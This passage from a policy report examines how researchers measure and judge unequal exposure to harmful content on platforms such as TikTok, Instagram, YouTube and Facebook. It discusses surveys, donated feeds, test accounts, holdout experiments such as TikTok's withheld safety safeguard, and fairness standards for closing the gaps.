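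The choice of script also explains why studies on the same subject can disagree. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reports that Instagram recommended accounts full of images of underweight women to users who had shown an interest in getting thin. For the Mexican account on eating disorders, such content appeared only in searches. Both results may be correct, because the first study tested how Instagram responds to someone who has already expressed an interest.

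### Surveys of what people remember

Surveys reach far more people than donated data, and researchers can also use them to ask about illness, mood and background. One of the largest is the OxWell Student Survey in England. In *Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content*, Bear, Soneson and colleagues analysed the survey's 2025 data from 32,102 pupils aged 11 to 18 at 49 schools and colleges, mostly in Liverpool and Oxfordshire. Of the 28,797 who answered the question, 34.5% said they had come across content about self-harm online in the past month.

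| Group | Saw self-harm content in the past month | Saw it "several times" |
|---|---|---|
| Boys | 24.2% | 3.5% |
| Girls | 42.4% | 8.0% |
| Transgender or gender-diverse pupils | 62.9% | 23.5% |

The gaps between groups are wider for repeated exposure. Transgender and gender-diverse pupils were 2.6 times as likely as boys to have seen any self-harm content, but 6.7 times as likely to have seen it several times. The survey included 749 pupils from this group, enough to measure their exposure, whereas a study the size of the TikTok ones would include very few.

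Bear and colleagues also asked pupils how the content had reached them, allowing more than one answer. Of those exposed, 66.2% chose "It appeared in my feed or was suggested while I was browsing". Only 7.5% said they had searched for it, and 8.1% said someone had shared it with them. They attribute the first figure to algorithms, but the wording also covers posts from friends and followed accounts, and pupils often cannot tell why a post is in their feed. The answers are therefore much stronger evidence that most of these pupils did not look for the content than that a recommender chose it.

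Groups also differed in how they reached self-harm content, which the totals don't show. Among Black pupils, 30% had seen such content, compared with 36% of white pupils. But after adjusting for other factors, Black pupils had about twice the odds of having found it only by searching. Pupils who had only searched were also more likely to see it repeatedly. A change to the feed might therefore help some groups less than others. Only 30 Black pupils were in the search-only group, so the difference needs checking in other data.

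Bear and colleagues did not ask pupils what kind of self-harm content they had seen, which could be anything from a graphic video to advice on getting help. In the 2023 survey, about two thirds of pupils who had searched for it gave potentially positive reasons, such as finding support. Surveys with narrower questions produce much lower figures.

In a newer survey, *Children’s exposure to suicide, self-harm, and eating disorder content on social media* (2026), the Molly Rose Foundation asked 1,825 pupils aged 13 to 17 at 21 UK schools about the previous week. In *Measurement of American adolescents’ experiences of online harms*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 482 US teenagers about the previous four weeks.

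| Survey | Content asked about | Period | Share who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear and colleagues, England | About self-harm | One month | 34.5% |
| Molly Rose Foundation, UK | Shows self-harm | One week | 11% |
| Molly Rose Foundation, UK | Encourages or promotes self-harm | One week | 5% |
| Lee and colleagues, United States | Encourages self-harm | Four weeks | 9.6% |

The periods, ages and countries differ as well as the wording, so the table is no basis for comparing England with the United States.

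In a survey of pupils by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity that campaigns for stricter regulation of social media, 47% of girls and 23% of boys had seen content the charity classed as high risk in the previous week. The figure was 57% among pupils with low wellbeing and 15% among those with high wellbeing. The most common type was content about feeling hopeless, despairing or suicidal, which 22% of all pupils had seen. That category might include a sad song as well as a suicide note, and it accounts for much of the 34% of pupils who had seen any high-risk content. Among pupils who had seen content promoting suicide, 22% had seen it ten or more times on a single platform within the week.

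Molly Rose Foundation's *Half of girls saw high risk suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorder content* describes an earlier round of the survey, which questioned 1,897 pupils shortly before the child-safety codes under Britain's Online Safety Act took effect in July 2025. The overall share who had seen high-risk content was 37% then and 34% in spring 2026. The charity concludes that little has changed, but its survey could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Pupils at the same school resemble one another, so 1,825 pupils from 21 schools provide less information than 1,825 chosen at random. If the correlation within schools is 0.02, a plausible value, the three-point fall has a margin of error of about five points. Among pupils with low wellbeing, the share fell from 68% to 57%, which would be an important change if it is real. The OxWell survey may provide a check, since its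 2025 answers date from before the codes and, according to the University of Oxford's *New study reveals a third of adolescents have seen self-harm content online* (2026), it runs every two years.

Surveys can also compare platforms. In the Molly Rose Foundation's survey, 76% of the pupils who had seen high-risk content had seen it on TikTok and 23% on Instagram. These figures partly reflect how many pupils use each app and for how long. Lee and colleagues asked about 20 platforms, including email and text messaging, and for some harms calculated rates among each platform's own users. They found that 42.8% of TikTok users said it had disrupted their sleep, compared with 28.3% of Instagram users and 0.6% of email users. These rates account for how many people use each platform but not for how long they use it.

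*Risks faced by teens online vary by platform, study shows* (Medzerian, 2026) reports that the worst platform differed by type of harm, which a single ranking of platforms would hide. Unwanted contact and sexual advances were most common on Snapchat, while Instagram tended to have more violent images, unwanted sexual images and content that made teenagers feel worse about themselves. Stanford University led the study, using a survey panel run by the University of Southern California. It later appeared in a medical journal, with a sample of 472 teenagers.

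Lee and colleagues also asked about experiences offline. Teenagers were more than six times as likely to have seen violent imagery online as offline (10.5% versus 1.6%), but less than twice as likely to have come across content encouraging self-harm (9.6% versus 5.1%). Girls were nearly twice as likely as boys to have felt worse about themselves because of what others posted or said (29.1% versus 15.5%). Family income, parents' education and parental controls had no statistically significant link with online harm. The survey included fewer than 500 teenagers, so it could have missed modest differences, especially among users of a single platform.

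Every survey of this kind depends on memory, which can vary between groups. Like the detectors in the section on defining harm, memory has a recall rate and a false-alarm rate. Suppose that 40% of distressed pupils and 40% of other pupils saw self-harm content last month. If 90% of the distressed pupils who saw it remember it, but only 60% of the others do, the survey will report 36% for distressed pupils and 24% for the rest. People in distress may well notice and remember such posts more, so surveys probably exaggerate the gap between pupils with low and high wellbeing, though researchers can't tell by how much from a survey alone.

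### Combining the methods

An auditor can estimate these memory errors by asking a few hundred of the people surveyed to donate their feeds as well. Comparing their answers with their feeds gives a recall and false-alarm rate for each group, which the auditor can use to correct the full survey, just as they would correct a detector's results. This works only if the donors remember about as well as everyone else surveyed.

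Test accounts are most useful for following up a specific suspicion. For instance, if donated feeds show that people who watch recovery videos also receive harmful ones, matched accounts can test whether watching recovery videos is enough to cause this. Other designs are better for separating the system's part from the user's. Examples include a browser panel that recorded Facebook advertisements and a holdout group of randomly chosen users who do not get a change to the system (see "Finding out whether the system causes the gap").

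The costs in the table are rough comparisons, since they depend on the platform and on how much labelling the auditor needs.

| Method | Whose exposure it covers | What content it records | Where the group labels come from | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform logs joined to a survey | Users who answer the survey | Everything shown, but someone has to label it | Survey answers and the platform's own records | Low for collecting data and high for labelling, but only the platform can do it |
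| Donated feeds | Volunteers, often fewer than 100 | Videos in the downloaded file that are still online | Survey answers or a reported diagnosis | High per person, for recruitment, privacy protection and looking up videos |
| Test accounts | No real users | Everything shown to the account | The researchers' choice of profile | Low per account, but a reliable comparison needs many accounts |
| Surveys | Hundreds to tens of thousands of people | What people noticed, remember and are willing to report | Survey answers | Low per person, with no labelling of posts |

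## Finding out whether the system causes the gap

Meta's researchers could not tell whether body-focused posts had made teenagers feel worse or whether unhappy teenagers had gone looking for them. Similarly, most of the studies in the previous section establish that one group sees more harmful content than another, but not why. Closing the gap requires knowing its cause, because a remedy for the wrong cause may change nothing.

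### Where a gap can come from

| Source of the gap | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Users' own searches and follows | People in group B follow accounts that promote extreme dieting | Offers of help next to search results, or an easy way to clear out old follows |
| What is available | Moderators miss more hate speech in B's language, so there is more of it to show | More moderators who read that language |
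| Advertisers' targeting | A scammer asks for an audience over 65 | Stricter checks on advertisers, or fewer targeting options |
| The ranking | The system gives harmful videos higher scores for people in B | A change to the scores |

These sources can depend on one another. Suppose someone searches once for sad songs, and the ranking then fills the feed with despairing videos. The feed would have stayed ordinary without the search, or with a ranking that did not keep repeating a theme. Either change would have prevented all of the harm, so there is no correct percentage to attribute to the algorithm. Feedback between users and ranking probably makes such cases common. An auditor can still ask how much exposure would change if one particular factor were different.

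### Compared with what?

The claim that the algorithm causes the gap therefore means little until the auditor names the alternative they are comparing the algorithm with. The table gives made-up figures for the share of harmful content in two groups' feeds under the current system and three alternatives.

| Feed | Group A | Group B | Gap in points | What the current feed adds to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
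| Current feed | 3% | 10% | 7 | |
| Posts from followed accounts, newest first | 2% | 6% | 4 | 3 |
| The same popular posts for everyone | 2% | 2% | 0 | 7 |
| Current feed with a safeguard against repetition | 2.5% | 5.5% | 3 | 4 |

The last column is the rise in B's exposure minus the rise in A's. For the time-ordered feed, that is (10 − 6) − (3 − 2) = 3.

A platform that quotes three points and a critic who quotes seven can both be right if they use different baselines. Comparing with a time-ordered feed tends to understate the system's effect, because many people found the accounts they follow through the platform's suggestions. It is also an odd comparison for an app like TikTok, where strangers supply much of the feed. Comparing with a non-personalised feed captures everything that personalisation does, including responding to what users deliberately choose, so the seven points would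 reflect both the system and its users' choices.

The most modest comparison, and often the most useful, is between the current feed and the same feed with a safeguard added. Researchers don't have to decide what a neutral feed would look like, and they measure harm that the platform knows how to avoid. But the comparison tests only that safeguard, so if the safeguard is weak, the measured effect will be small even where the ranking does great damage.

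### Advertisements that anyone could have seen

One way to isolate a cause is to look for cases where the other causes are absent. Researchers can find such cases in advertising because Facebook tells users how an advertiser chose its audience. For *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) enrolled 184 US Facebook users, 132 of whom supplied enough advertisements to analyse. A browser extension recorded the advertisements in each person's desktop feed, along with Facebook's targeting information, for three months between November 2021 and September 2022.

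The researchers and two trained students then labelled a random sample of 32,587 advertisements by hand. To judge whether an offer was deceptive, they visited the advertiser's website and read reviews. Each month, participants also reported which of the advertisements shown to them they disliked. They disliked about half of those labelled clickbait, deceptive or potentially prohibited by Facebook's rules, and 44% of those on sensitive subjects such as loans, gambling and weight loss, compared with 29% of neutral advertisements. Ali and colleagues called the four more disliked categories "problematic", although they include advertisements for some useful things, such as savings accounts.

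Problematic advertisements made up 10% of what the median participant saw, but more than three times that for some people. Deceptive advertisements were the most concentrated, with 36 participants receiving 80% of them, while 80% of neutral advertisements were spread over 60 people. The Gini coefficient was 0.69 for deceptive advertisements and 0.48 for neutral ones. Chance explains part of that difference, because with only about four deceptive advertisements per participant in the sample, it would raise a coefficient of 0.48 to around 0.55 on its own.

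To separate the advertisers' role in the gap from Facebook's, the researchers repeated their group comparisons using only advertisements that advertisers had made available to all adults in the country. These made up 22% of the problematic advertisements. The table gives differences in percentage points after adjusting for participants' other traits. An asterisk marks statistically significant results at the 5% level.

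| Group and type of advertisement | All advertisements | Only those open to all US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Born before 1980, all problematic types | +5.1* | +7.7* |
| Born before 1980, clickbait | +1.7* | +4.1* |
| Black participants, clickbait | +1.3* | +1.1 |
| Hispanic participants, deceptive | +0.5 | +2.8* |
| Women, financial | −4.5* | −4.6* |

The result for older people is the most convincing. They saw more clickbait even when advertisers had not targeted them, so a ban on targeting by age would not remove the gap. Advertisers also contributed to it. Age was the targeting option they used most, and they included older people in the target audience more often for clickbait and deceptive advertisements than for neutral ones.

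Ali and colleagues' figures do not support their further conclusion that Black participants saw more clickbait only when advertisers targeted them. The estimated gap hardly changed, from 1.3 points to 1.1. It was no longer significant because it was based on far fewer advertisements, which widened the 95% confidence interval to between −2 and +4 points, so Facebook's delivery could have produced all of this skew or none of it.

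The Hispanic result appeared only among the untargeted advertisements, and it is fragile for a different reason. The panel had only 16 Hispanic participants, and if 22% of the deceptive advertisements were untargeted, the whole sample contained about 120 untargeted deceptive advertisements. The researchers also ran 36 comparisons in this part of the analysis without correcting for how many they ran, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. This result passed a stricter 1% threshold, so it is worth testing again on a larger group.

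Looking only at untargeted advertisements rules out the advertiser's choice of audience as the cause of the skew, but other explanations remain. Older participants may have clicked on more clickbait, and the delivery system would have learned from that. Competition between advertisers also matters, because clickbait can win auctions for older users cheaply if most advertisers are bidding for younger ones. The researchers could not see advertisers' budgets. They traced part of the skew to Facebook's delivery optimisation but did not identify what the optimisation was responding to.

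Some advertisers also let the platform choose their audience. With a "lookalike audience", the advertiser supplies a list of customers and Facebook finds people who resemble them. Up to a quarter of the advertisements on sensitive subjects other than finance used this option. If such an advertisement reaches mostly problem gamblers, both the advertiser's list and Facebook's matching contributed, so remedies aimed at only one of the two companies could fail.

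### Simulated users who leave a real user's path

Videos that people choose themselves have no equivalent of an untargeted advertisement. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with simulated users that first follow a real person's path and then diverge from it.

The histories came from a representative panel of American desktop users, whose browsing the research company Nielsen recorded from October 2021 to December 2022. For each of 125 histories, four logged-in bots first watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then carried on with the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three let YouTube decide. One always took the top video in the sidebar, another took a random video from the top 30 there,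 and the last took a random one from the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers then calculated

user's preference = partisanship of what the real user watched − partisanship of what the bot watched

A positive result means that the person went on to watch more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied.

Histories dominated by far-right videos made up only about 1% of the total, so the researchers deliberately selected 93 of them, plus 32 centrist histories for comparison.

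With centrist histories, all four bots ended up watching similar material. With far-right histories, the bots that followed recommendations drifted towards moderate videos, while the bot that copied the real user did not. This difference was largest for the heaviest viewers. Each extra far-right video among the first 60 widened the difference by 0.002 to 0.003, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. Twenty extra videos would widen it by at least half a standard deviation. A test with far-left histories gave similar results.

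Another experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user starts watching different videos. Bots watched 30 far-right videos and then videos from a centrist user's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. The homepage took longer to adjust when the bots had started with 120 far-right videos. Thirty videos may be quick for a change of political taste, but it is a lot to ask of someone trying to stop watching videos about self-harm, who has to choose something else each time while YouTube still recommends them.

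These experiments are serious evidence that users' own choices can produce a gap. If heavy viewers of extreme material choose more extreme content than the system recommends, milder recommendations may not help them much. Hosseinmardi and colleagues suggest paying more attention to the supply of and demand for such material. They point out that after the right-wing network Parler shut down, its users found similar content elsewhere.

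However, both sides of the comparison used YouTube with its recommender switched on. If a sidebar has 30 videos, three of them extreme, and a user always picks an extreme one, a bot that picks at random would watch 10% extreme videos and the user 100%. This method would attribute the whole difference to the user's preference, even though the user might never have come across those three videos without the sidebar. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that the recommendations were milder than people's choices, but people presumably made some of those choices from recommendations. They did not measure what people would have watched without recommendations.

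The study also measured political partisanship, channel by channel, and its conclusions may not apply to other kinds of harm. Someone who cannot look away from a distressing clip has not chosen it in the way a far-right enthusiast chooses far-right videos, and in a feed like TikTok's the system picks the next video whatever the viewer does. The study had practical limits too: the histories left out phones, the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and YouTube had already changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce borderline content.

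The design would suit an audit of harm. An auditor could take donated histories from people with and without eating disorders, have bots replay them with the same watch time for each video, and then let the bots follow the recommendations. If the bots that began with the first group's histories continued to receive more dieting videos than the others, even after they stopped lingering on such videos, preference would be a poor explanation for the gap.

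### TikTok's holdout

A platform can experiment on real users instead of simulating them, by changing the system for most users and keeping a random holdout group on the old version. Because the holdout group is chosen at random, any later difference between the two groups, beyond sampling error, comes from the change.

TikTok's *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (December 2021) announced tests of ways to avoid showing people one video after another on subjects such as extreme dieting, sadness or breakups. TikTok said such videos might be fine singly but "problematic if viewed in clusters". The announcement did not mention a holdout, but by early 2022 TikTok had given the new version to 90% of its US users and kept it from the other 10%, about 15 million people.

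That information comes from an internal document of March 2023. Bloomberg Businessweek disclosed the document in an August 2026 article, which the blog post *The Headline Shook Me* (2026) reproduces. According to the document, the decision was "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core metrics. TikTok told Businessweek that the test was routine and evaluated whether its safety changes were working as intended. One experiment can measure both the effect on core metrics and whether the safety changes work.

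For an auditor, the interesting result would be the effect on each group. With the made-up figures from the earlier table, the calculation is

effect on the gap = (B without the safeguard − B with it) − (A without − A with)

= (10 − 5.5) − (3 − 2.5) = 4 points

TikTok could do this for any group it records, such as users aged 13 to 17, or for people who already watched a lot of sad videos, as long as it defined that group by what they watched before the test began. Facebook's test of a penalty on borderline nudity went further by enrolling only heavily exposed users, so that a large, unaffected majority could not dilute the result.

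A safety question of this kind can be answered with far fewer than 15 million people. Suppose despairing videos dominate the feeds of 1% of a group without the safeguard and 0.5% with it. Detecting that difference takes about 4,700 group members with the safeguard and as many without it, by the sample-size formula in the section on choosing groups. If the group makes up 1% of users, a random holdout of 470,000 people, about 0.3% of TikTok's US users at the time, would include enough of its members.

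Small changes in engagement are much harder to detect. If 60% of users open the app on a given day, a 10% holdout can reliably detect a change of about 0.04 percentage points in that figure, while a 1% holdout can reliably detect only changes of about 0.11 points or more. The size of the group is therefore easier to explain as a way to measure daily use than as a way to measure safety.

In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked TikTok for the complete results, including any differences between the two groups, and for the number of minors in each group by age. The results are not public, but together with those numbers they would help a lot to show whether the safeguard worked and for whom.

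### What one user's feed can establish

The public knows of one member of the holdout, a 16-year-old boy from New York. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026) reports that TikTok randomly assigned him to the group on 25 January 2022 and that he died by suicide in February.

TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks, an average of 540 a day. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users* (2026) reports that 73% followed the platform's rules but had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles, and almost 10% broke the rules. A count of rule-breaking videos would have included only about one in eight of the videos in these two groups. However, the 73% is a broad category that includes videos about breakups and suicide awareness, some of which might help a viewer.

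The document attributes the boy's feed to the missing safeguard, but nobody can know what he would have seen if it had been in place. His searches for songs about loneliness and hopelessness probably prompted the system to send more such content, according to the document. The day before he died, he also searched for posts about suicide. A safeguard against repetition might have interrupted the stream of videos or only reduced it.

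His case also cannot show how common such feeds were. TikTok does not normally examine individual histories and looked at his because a journalist had asked about him. If the safeguard had made no difference, there would have been about nine feeds like his among the users who had it for every one in the holdout, because nine times as many users had it. Detecting an effect would therefore require counting such feeds in both groups. His case does show that TikTok's system could send a minor thousands of such videos in two weeks, most of them within the rules, while a measure designed to prevent this was switched off for him.

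### Placebo safety tools

New York's lawsuit against TikTok describes a different kind of test, one that used a placebo. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports on parts of the complaint that a court unsealed in October. The state alleges that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of users, including children, a version of its "Algo Refresh" tool that did nothing. People use the tool to reset their recommendations, often to get away from content they no longer want. Users in the placebo group allegedly believed they had reset their feeds when the feeds had stayed the same. The state says TikTok was studying time on the app and advertising revenue.

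According to the complaint, a product manager for digital wellbeing objected in an internal chat that the feature was about transparency and control, and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations in court filings. A spokesperson said the company, like most others, regularly tests new features to understand how they work in the real world.

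People who think they have reset their feed may behave differently, for instance by making more effort to swipe past sad videos, and the system would respond to that. Comparing the working tool with a placebo is scientifically useful because it separates the effect of the reset from the effect of the belief. But an auditor who wants to know whether the tool reduces exposure rarely needs to separate the two, and can find out without deceiving anybody.

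One way is to leave the tool working for everyone and show a reminder about it to a random half of users. Suppose that 12% of the people who get the reminder use the tool, compared with 2% of the rest, and that harmful content makes up 4.7% of the first half's feeds and 5.0% of the second's. If the reminder has no other effect on what people see, then

effect on those who used the tool because of the reminder = (5.0 − 4.7) / (0.12 − 0.02) = 3 points

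The drawback is that the study needs roughly a hundred times as many people as one in which researchers could switch the tool on and off directly, because the reminder changes the behaviour of only one person in ten. A platform with 150 million users in one country usually has enough people for this, except in very small groups.

### When withholding protection is defensible

New York's amended complaint also covers the holdout. Attorney General Letitia James argues that TikTok gave users in such tests an experience "less safe by design", according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026). TikTok confirmed in a court filing that some users in its tests may have "continued to receive the original experience", but denied that this made the platform less safe for them.

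The two sides are using different baselines. People who kept the old version lost nothing compared with the app as it was in the summer of 2021, but they lacked a protection that the other 90% of users had. The 2021 baseline would be harder to defend for anyone who had the safeguard and then lost it. Published accounts are unclear about whether this happened, since some describe users who kept the old version and others describe TikTok switching the safeguard off.

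Holdouts are defensible because a safeguard that sounds sensible may fail or backfire, as when a filter for eating-disorder content also removes videos that support recovery. Without a comparison group, a platform could promote a useless measure for years, and outsiders could not prove otherwise. Withholding a safeguard from 10% of users also protects more people during the test than the usual practice of trying a feature on a small group first.

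Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* draws a less favourable conclusion from the 90% figure. A company that gives a change to nearly everyone at once probably already expects it to work. Medical researchers justify withholding a treatment by genuine doubt about whether it is better, and they seek patients' consent. If TikTok had little doubt about the benefit, it mainly stood to learn how much engagement it would lose, and the people who bore the risk had not agreed to take part.

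The internal document recommended cutting the holdout to less than 1% of users and limiting each person's time in it to seven days, down from six months or a year. It noted that even then, at least 1.8 million Americans would be without the safeguard. A former leader of a TikTok safety team told Businessweek that the group had been far too large, and that the test should have left out minors and dangerous content such as suicide videos.

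Using a smaller group is an easy improvement, because a safety test needs few people. The seven-day limit is a drawback, because feedback loops take time to build. In the Facebook test, the two sides were still moving apart after three weeks. A one-week test could show almost no effect from a safeguard that has a large effect over three months. A platform could instead run the test for longer but give people the safeguard as soon as their exposure passes a limit fixed in advance. It would then measure the share of each group that reaches the limit, with and without the safeguard, and nobody would have to stay in a harmful feed to provide the data.

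Leaving minors out of the test protects them while it runs, but then nobody learns whether the safeguard works for the users who may need it most. A platform can avoid this by giving every minor some version of the safeguard and comparing a weaker setting with a stronger one. If fewer teenagers end up with feeds of despairing content under the stronger setting, the platform learns that the safeguard works without having left any of them unprotected.

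## Judging whether a gap is unfair

Two people can accept every figure in an audit and still disagree about whether the platform has treated the more exposed group unfairly, because they hold different standards of fairness. Six standards are common, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same feeds.

### Six standards

For each group, expected harm is e × h, where e is the number of harmful items in every 100 that a member sees and h is the harm each of those items does to a typical member. Net benefit is v − e × h, where v is the benefit a member gets from the other items.

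| Standard | The policy is fair if |
|---|---|
| Equal exposure | e is the same in both groups |
| Equal expected harm | e × h is the same in both groups |
| Equal net benefit | v − e × h is the same in both groups |
| Priority to the worst-off | No other available policy would leave the worst-off group better off |
| Ceiling | No user's exposure exceeds a fixed limit |
| Envy-freeness | No user would prefer another user's recommendations |

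Philosophers usually associate this strict form of priority to the worst-off with John Rawls. A milder version gives extra weight to gains for worse-off people without ignoring everyone else.

Suppose people in group A see 4 harmful items per 100, each doing 1 unit of harm, while people in group B see 2, each doing 3 units. The rest of the feed is worth 10 units to people in A and 14 to people in B.

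| Measure | Group A | Group B | Group that looks worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 4 | 2 | A |
| Expected harm | 4 | 6 | B |
| Net benefit | 6 | 8 | A |

Which feed exceeds a ceiling depends on the ceiling's units. Only A's feed exceeds a limit of 3 harmful items, and only B's exceeds a limit of 5 units of harm. Envy-freeness depends on whether either group would prefer the other's feed. People in A would suffer 2 units of harm from B's feed, so they would prefer it if its other items were worth more than 8 units to them. People in B would suffer 12 units from A's feed, so they would prefer it only if its other items were worth more than 20. A is therefore more likely to envy B, although B suffers more harm.

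The same number of harmful items does three times as much harm in group B, so a policy can equalise both exposure and expected harm only by showing neither group any harmful items. A platform that can't remove them all has to choose between the two goals. Suppose the groups are the same size and, for every 100 items shown to one person in each group, the platform can remove two harmful items in total across the two people.

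| Aim | Harmful items left, A and B | Harm, A and B | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removals | 4 and 2 | 4 and 6 | 10 |
| Equal exposure | 2 and 2 | 2 and 6 | 8 |
| Equal harm, or priority to the worst-off | 3 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| Least total harm | 4 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 4 |

Equalising exposure uses both removals on A and doesn't help B, the group that suffers more harm. Using both on B prevents the most harm overall but leaves A with all the harm that remains.

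Auditors seldom know h, and comparing one person's suffering with another's is difficult. They can still report a break-even figure. A sees twice as many harmful items as B, so B suffers more only if each item harms B more than twice as much as it harms A, and readers can judge how plausible that is. Sometimes the break-even figure is enough to show who suffers more. In Meta's study, teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw 3.2 times as much eating-disorder-adjacent content as other teenagers. Their expected harm was therefore greater unless each post harmed them less than about a third as much as it harmed the others, which is hard to believe.

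### Envy-freeness and clicks

Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Online Certification of Preference-Based Fairness for Personalized Recommender Systems*, propose envy-freeness as a test that allows feeds to differ when people's tastes do. A system passes if, for every pair of users m and n,

value to m of n's feed ≤ value to m of m's own feed + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. Checking every pair is impractical on a large platform, so a looser version lets a small share of users fail the test and ignores envy of a small share of other people's feeds. To run the audit, the platform sometimes shows a user what it would have recommended to somebody else and records the response. This never requires comparing one person's satisfaction with another's.

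However, the test is reliable for harmful content only if it measures value well. Do and colleagues define value as expected reward, which on most platforms means engagement. In this report's first two-group model, people in B click on 35% of the items in their own feed and would click on 30% of the items in A's. People in A would also click less in B's feed than in their own. By this measure neither group envies the other, so the system passes the test even though B's feed is entirely harmful.

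The system that shows everyone the weight-loss video also passes, because all feeds are identical and nobody can prefer another user's. People in B would be much better off with ordinary items, but no other user has such a feed for them to envy.

The auditor would catch more cases where people regret what they watch by asking them which feed they prefer instead of counting clicks. The test would still involve showing dieting videos to people who might be vulnerable to them, and swapping feeds could reveal a stranger's illness. Do and colleagues leave such ethical and privacy questions to the auditor. Their method limits how far the reward may fall during the test, but a limit measured in clicks would not prevent harm.

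Envy-freeness is most useful when a platform gives some people a safer feed and withholds it from others who would want it, as TikTok may have done with its holdout group.

### Did people choose it?

Platforms often defend a gap by saying that people in the more exposed group chose what they watched. Many philosophers hold that inequality is unfair when it results from bad luck but acceptable when it results from free choice. On that view, an adult who seeks out horror films has no grounds to complain about seeing more gore than other people.

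Users choose some kinds of content more freely than others. Heavy viewers of far-right videos on YouTube chose more partisan material than its recommendations alone would have supplied. But few of the English pupils who had seen self-harm content had searched for it, and Twitter's ranking picked political tweets that users liked less. The defence that users chose what they saw may therefore hold for one kind of content but not another on the same platform, so an auditor should assess it separately for each.

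One practical test of whether a gap is unfair is whether people can stop the harmful recommendations. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports the European Commission's view that tapping "not interested" on TikTok stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. If so, someone who once sought out sad videos but has since asked for fewer is no longer choosing them. TikTok rejects the Commission's account and says it gives users "direct and intuitive control".

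The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what people explicitly say they want, instead of on signals such as how long they watch. Explicit requests would be a better guide to what people choose, but following them would not always prevent harm, because a person with anorexia may ask for weight-loss tips. Even with better data about preferences, TikTok could not both respect that request and protect the person's health. Lawmakers partly address this problem by giving less weight to children's choices than to adults'.

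### Equality that helps nobody

If 1% of user A's feed and 3% of user B's is harmful, a platform could close the gap by raising A's share to 3%, but nobody would gain. Anyone who values equality for its own sake has to say that this change is an improvement in at least one respect, which many people find absurd. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. Do and colleagues make a similar point about recommendations. Some people's tastes are easier to satisfy than others', so making satisfaction equal generally means serving the best-served users worse, "for the benefit of no one".

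Egalitarians can reply that equality is one value among several and that the extra harm to A easily outweighs it. This is a reasonable defence of equality, but it does not justify using the gap as the only target. A team whose only goal was a smaller gap might show people more harmful content without noticing. In the last row of the feedback-loop table, the gap between two users fell to zero while their exposure almost doubled.

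Priority to the worst-off gives no reason to raise A's exposure when B gains nothing from it. But it can leave everyone else much worse off. Suppose A is nine times as large as B, and a change lowers B's exposure from 3% to 2% while raising A's from 1% to 2%. Overall prevalence rises from 1.2% to 2%. Under the strict version, this change is justified, provided B was the worse-off group and still is. Total harm falls only if each harmful item does more than nine times as much damage to people in B as to people in A.

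An auditor can avoid most of this difficulty by looking first for changes that reduce B's exposure without increasing A's. Facebook's penalty on borderline nudity came close to this, because it applied only to the feeds of people who were already seeing a lot of it.

### Protection that cuts people off

Restricting what a group sees in order to protect it may also remove content its members value. The TikTok users with eating disorders received about 3.6 recovery videos for each video promoting the disorders, so a filter that removed both would leave them better off only if each harmful video did more than 3.6 times as much harm as each recovery video did good. The true ratio could be higher or lower, particularly because many recovery videos also contain harmful elements.

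Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds* alleges that Instagram's sensitive-content policy limited teenagers' access to safe LGBTQ+ content for months. The campaign group also ran five test accounts in spring 2025 with the default protections for teenagers on. Instagram recommended sensitive content to all five accounts and material about body image or disordered eating to four. Filters can thus block useful content while letting harmful content through. The test is weak evidence of how often harmful content gets through, because the young adults who ran the accounts decided for themselves what to flag, and one flagged only two items in two weeks.

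A platform that guesses which users need protection will get some of them wrong. Suppose 3% of users are vulnerable, and software flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. About two thirds of the people flagged are then not vulnerable. If the platform restricts the feed of everyone flagged, it is mostly restricting people who gain nothing from it. The mistakes matter much less if the platform offers the restricted feed and lets people decline.

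A ban on social media for teenagers is the bluntest protection of this kind, because it takes away the benefits along with the harm. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, notes that most EU governments have turned towards such bans and objects that the bans regulate children instead of companies. Supporters could answer that a ban works even if nobody has fixed the feed. But that depends on how well platforms can check ages, and all the children Revealing Reality interviewed in Mexico had accounts that listed them as adults.

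### Treating groups differently

Equalising harm may require different rules for different groups, which can itself be discrimination. If a platform limited dieting videos for women but not for men, a woman training for a marathon could fairly complain that it had restricted her feed because of her sex. American law distinguishes "disparate treatment", which means treating people differently because of a protected trait, from "disparate impact", which means that one rule for everyone has unequal effects. A platform that reduces disparate impact by setting different rules for different groups risks disparate treatment.

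A platform can often avoid the problem by applying the same rule to everyone, with effects only where exposure is high. A daily limit on dieting videos, for example, would leave most feeds unchanged and alter those of the people who watch the most of these videos, whatever their sex. But a limit that suits most people may be too high for someone with an eating disorder, so using a single rule for equal treatment means giving up some protection.

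Using health data to set a personal limit raises both privacy and fairness problems. Age is the main exception, because legislators already require platforms to treat minors differently.

### The EU Digital Services Act

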